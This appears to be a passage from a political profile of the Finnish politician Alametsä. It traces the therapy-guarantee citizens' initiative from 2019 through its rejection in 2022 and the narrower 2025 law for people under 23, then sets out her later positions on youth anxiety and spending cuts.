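The campaign for a therapy guarantee was a response to long waits. In 2019, patients waited about seven to twelve months between a first visit to a health centre and the start of psychotherapy subsidised by Kela, the state social insurance institution. Kela paid only for people whose ability to work or study was at risk, which left out those on disability pensions, and patients paid part of the cost themselves. People in the region around Helsinki used this therapy almost three times as often as people in Lapland, where the need was greater.

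These figures come from the text of the initiative, Kansalaisaloite.fi's *Terapiatakuu mielenterveyspalveluihin pääsyn nopeuttamiseksi* (2019), so they are part of a campaign's argument for change. But the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health described a similar weakness in its statement on the initiative, writing that mental health services were fragmented and that primary care, which local health centres provide, delivered too little of the treatment (Sosiaali- ja terveysministeriö, 2020).

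Finnish citizens can put a bill before the Eduskunta if they collect 50,000 signatures within six months. The organisers opened the initiative on 20 February 2019. By August they had 52,101 signatures online and, by their own estimate, another 953 on paper. Their bill would have required health centres to assess a patient's need within three weekdays of first contact, and to start short psychotherapy or another psychosocial treatment within four weeks of the assessment. It had no age limit and did not require a specialist's diagnosis first.

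The organisers estimated that the guarantee would cost about 35 million euros a year, for some 125,000 courses of treatment. They expected it to save 340 million a year because 7,500 people would return to work, claim fewer benefits and pay more tax. That was probably too optimistic. Mielenterveyden keskusliitto, a national mental health association that supported the guarantee, later estimated the saving from the same 7,500 people at 166 million. Even that estimate depends on therapy getting 6 percent of all patients back to work.

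Alametsä was one of several organisers of the initiative. The Eduskunta's health committee later heard her and Kalle Erkkilä as the initiative's authors, according to *Valiokunnan mietintö StVM 21/2022 vp* (Eduskunta, 2022). Pia Hytönen is also on the official list of organisers.

### Rejection in 2022

Eight parties in the Eduskunta backed the initiative in 2019, but the new government left it out of its programme. Krista Kiuru, the Social Democratic minister responsible, said the parties had considered it in coalition talks, and that a time limit for mental health care would have to wait for a wider reform of health services. A group of MPs challenged this delay in the Eduskunta's *Kirjallinen kysymys KK 91/2019 vp* (2019). In February 2020 the health committee decided to make the therapy guarantee part of the care guarantee, the general time limit for access to non-urgent treatment.

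The government, which included the Greens, proposed its reform of the care guarantee in 2022. The reform shortened the maximum wait for a first appointment in primary care from three months to seven days, with an interim limit of 14 days. The seven-day limit covered counselling and some brief psychosocial support, but not short psychotherapy.

Mielenterveyden keskusliitto (2022), in *Lausunto sosiaali- ja terveysvaliokunnalle*, complained that the bill ignored the committee's 2020 decision. Under the government's two-tier system, any service that could not start within a week had to start within three months. The association wanted a separate four-week limit for therapy. It accepted that a week was too short to assess a patient, choose a suitable therapy and find someone to provide it, but argued that three months was too long because delay makes treatment less effective.

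Opposition MPs took up the original text, and Päivi Räsänen, a Christian Democrat, twice introduced it as her own bill. The Eduskunta's *PTK 120/2022 vp* (2022) records that on 9 November 2022 Arja Juvonen of the Finns Party proposed making psychotherapy part of primary care, in line with the initiative. A week later the Eduskunta passed the government's bill and rejected the initiative and Räsänen's versions of it, according to its *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 124/2022 vp* (2022). Alametsä, then an MEP, could not vote on the bill. Her party was in the government, whose reform left out the four-week limit she had campaigned for.

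### The law of 2025

Petteri Orpo's conservative-led government, which took office in 2023 with the Greens in opposition, revived the therapy guarantee. Its programme promised children and young people equal access to short psychotherapy or other effective treatment. The resulting law has applied since 1 May 2025 and covers everyone under 23. Treatment must start within 28 days of a professional establishing that the patient needs it, and it is free, according to Sosiaali- ja terveysministeriö's *Lapsille ja nuorille terapiatakuu*.

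Short psychotherapy here means at most about 20 to 25 sessions with a psychotherapist, after a doctor has assessed the need, according to Sosiaali- ja terveysministeriö's *Ohjeistusta lasten ja nuorten terapiatakuun toteuttamiseen*. The alternative for milder symptoms is a shorter, structured treatment that a nurse or social worker trained in the method can give. Social services must start similar support within a month. In Helsinki, young people can ask for help at school, a health station or a Mieppi clinic, according to the City of Helsinki's *Therapy guarantee for children and young people to launch*.

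The 28 days begin only when a professional has identified the need. The first appointment has a separate limit of 14 days for this age group, so a young person could wait about six weeks after first asking for help. Providers may also take longer for medical or similar reasons, for example if a suitable therapy group will not start in time. If a health centre misses the deadline, the patient can complain but, unlike a client of social services, usually has no formal decision to appeal. The health committee discussed these points in *Valiokunnan mietintö StVM 26/2024 vp* (2024) but recommended that the Eduskunta pass the bill unchanged.

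The government set aside 23.4 million euros for 2025 and 35 million a year from 2026 for a guarantee limited to people under 23. In 2019 the campaign had estimated that 35 million a year would cover the whole population. It had probably underestimated the cost, though the two calculations rest on different assumptions. The government estimated that the guarantee would need about 4,000 staff trained in the right methods, and expected to manage without hiring many more people. Some experts who spoke to the committee doubted that there would be enough trained staff, and suggested introducing the guarantee in stages.

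Alametsä and her fellow organisers can take credit for the idea but not for the law. The law's four-week limit and choice of treatments closely follow their initiative, but a government that her party opposed wrote it five years later and made it much narrower than the initiative. By then politicians in several parties had taken up the idea. Sari Sarkomaa, from Orpo's National Coalition Party, had asked the previous government in 2020 to put the guarantee's aims into practice, which may help explain why it survived the change of government. The health ministry had also funded projects since 2020 to train staff in the treatments, and the guarantee would have been harder to introduce without them. On her website, Alametsä accurately writes only that she advocated for the law.

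### The dispute over the age limit

Several experts told the health committee that the guarantee should cover everyone under 29, the limit in Finland's Youth Act. An upper limit of 23 leaves out many students, and people often finish their studies and start work after that age. The committee accepted the lower limit because of the state of public finances, but asked the government to consider raising it in stages.

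In her dissent for the Greens, Forsgrén proposed writing the higher limit into the law. She argued that mental health problems were the main cause of incapacity for work among people aged 23 to 28, and that untreated problems cost society billions. The Social Democrats and the Left Alliance wanted the government to look into the same limit quickly and to create a separate mental health guarantee for the whole population. Kiuru, who now chaired the committee, signed their dissent. Her own government had left the therapy guarantee out of its programme five years earlier.

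They also objected that the government was making patients over 22 wait longer by extending the general limit for non-urgent primary care from 14 days to three months. A 23-year-old with anxiety can therefore wait three months for a first appointment, although a 22-year-old with the same symptoms has a right to start treatment within weeks.

If the age limit rose without more trained staff, health centres would have to share the same appointments among more patients, and people whose needs fell outside the guarantee could wait longer. The committee also heard that few of the treatments have strong evidence behind them, and that experts disagree on which ones the guarantee should include. Raising the limit in stages looks more workable than extending the guarantee to all ages at once, provided that the money for staff comes first.

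Alametsä wants the guarantee to cover everyone, as the 2019 initiative intended. This goes further than the amendment her party proposed in 2024, although Forsgrén's dissent also supported access for all ages in the long run. The Eduskunta's health committee asked the government to report on how the guarantee is working by 1 May 2027, shortly after the next national election.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

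Alametsä devotes much of her programme as an MP to opposing the Orpo government's spending cuts. On her website, she calls for reversing cuts to basic income support, education and health services, and for investing in affordable housing. She also wants better student housing, more financial support for students, protection for forests near the city, and hiking routes that are easier to reach by public transport. She lists school violence and LGBTQ+ rights among the issues she has worked on. She does not mention artificial intelligence on the site, despite her work on the AI Act.

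In September 2026 Alametsä joined a public argument about why so many young people are anxious. Anxiety diagnoses among students had risen by 40 percent since 2023. In Helsingin Sanomat, Finland's largest newspaper, Annika Saarikko, head of the national student health service, discussed the growth in screen time and stressed parents' responsibility for it. Alametsä replied in a press release, reported in Verde's *Alametsä* (2026), that it was lazy to look for the cause only in individuals.

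She thought this generation had grown up on screens largely because of the pandemic, when the government put very strict restrictions on children and young people. They followed lessons from home, and new students began their courses on video calls instead of meeting each other. She argued that these restrictions had not been the most effective way to protect people at high risk from the virus, and pointed out that Saarikko had been one of that government's leaders.

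The same criticism applies to her own party, which was also in that government. Ohisalo, whose Eduskunta seat Alametsä now fills, was interior minister from 2019 to 2021, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Maria Ohisalo*.

Alametsä also blamed cuts to the incomes of families and students, and rising child poverty. She said therapy was important but could not help someone who had run out of money and saw no future. When the health committee approved the therapy guarantee, it had warned that benefit cuts, weaker services and higher patient fees could together worsen young people's symptoms and increase the need for therapy.

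She reasonably argues that parents and social media cannot be the whole explanation, but the 40 percent rise does not show how much the pandemic or the cuts contributed. Most restrictions had ended by 2023, so the pandemic could explain a later increase only through delayed effects, and the cuts fit the timing better. Diagnoses can also rise because more people seek help or get an appointment, and the health committee had expected the therapy guarantee to increase demand for care.
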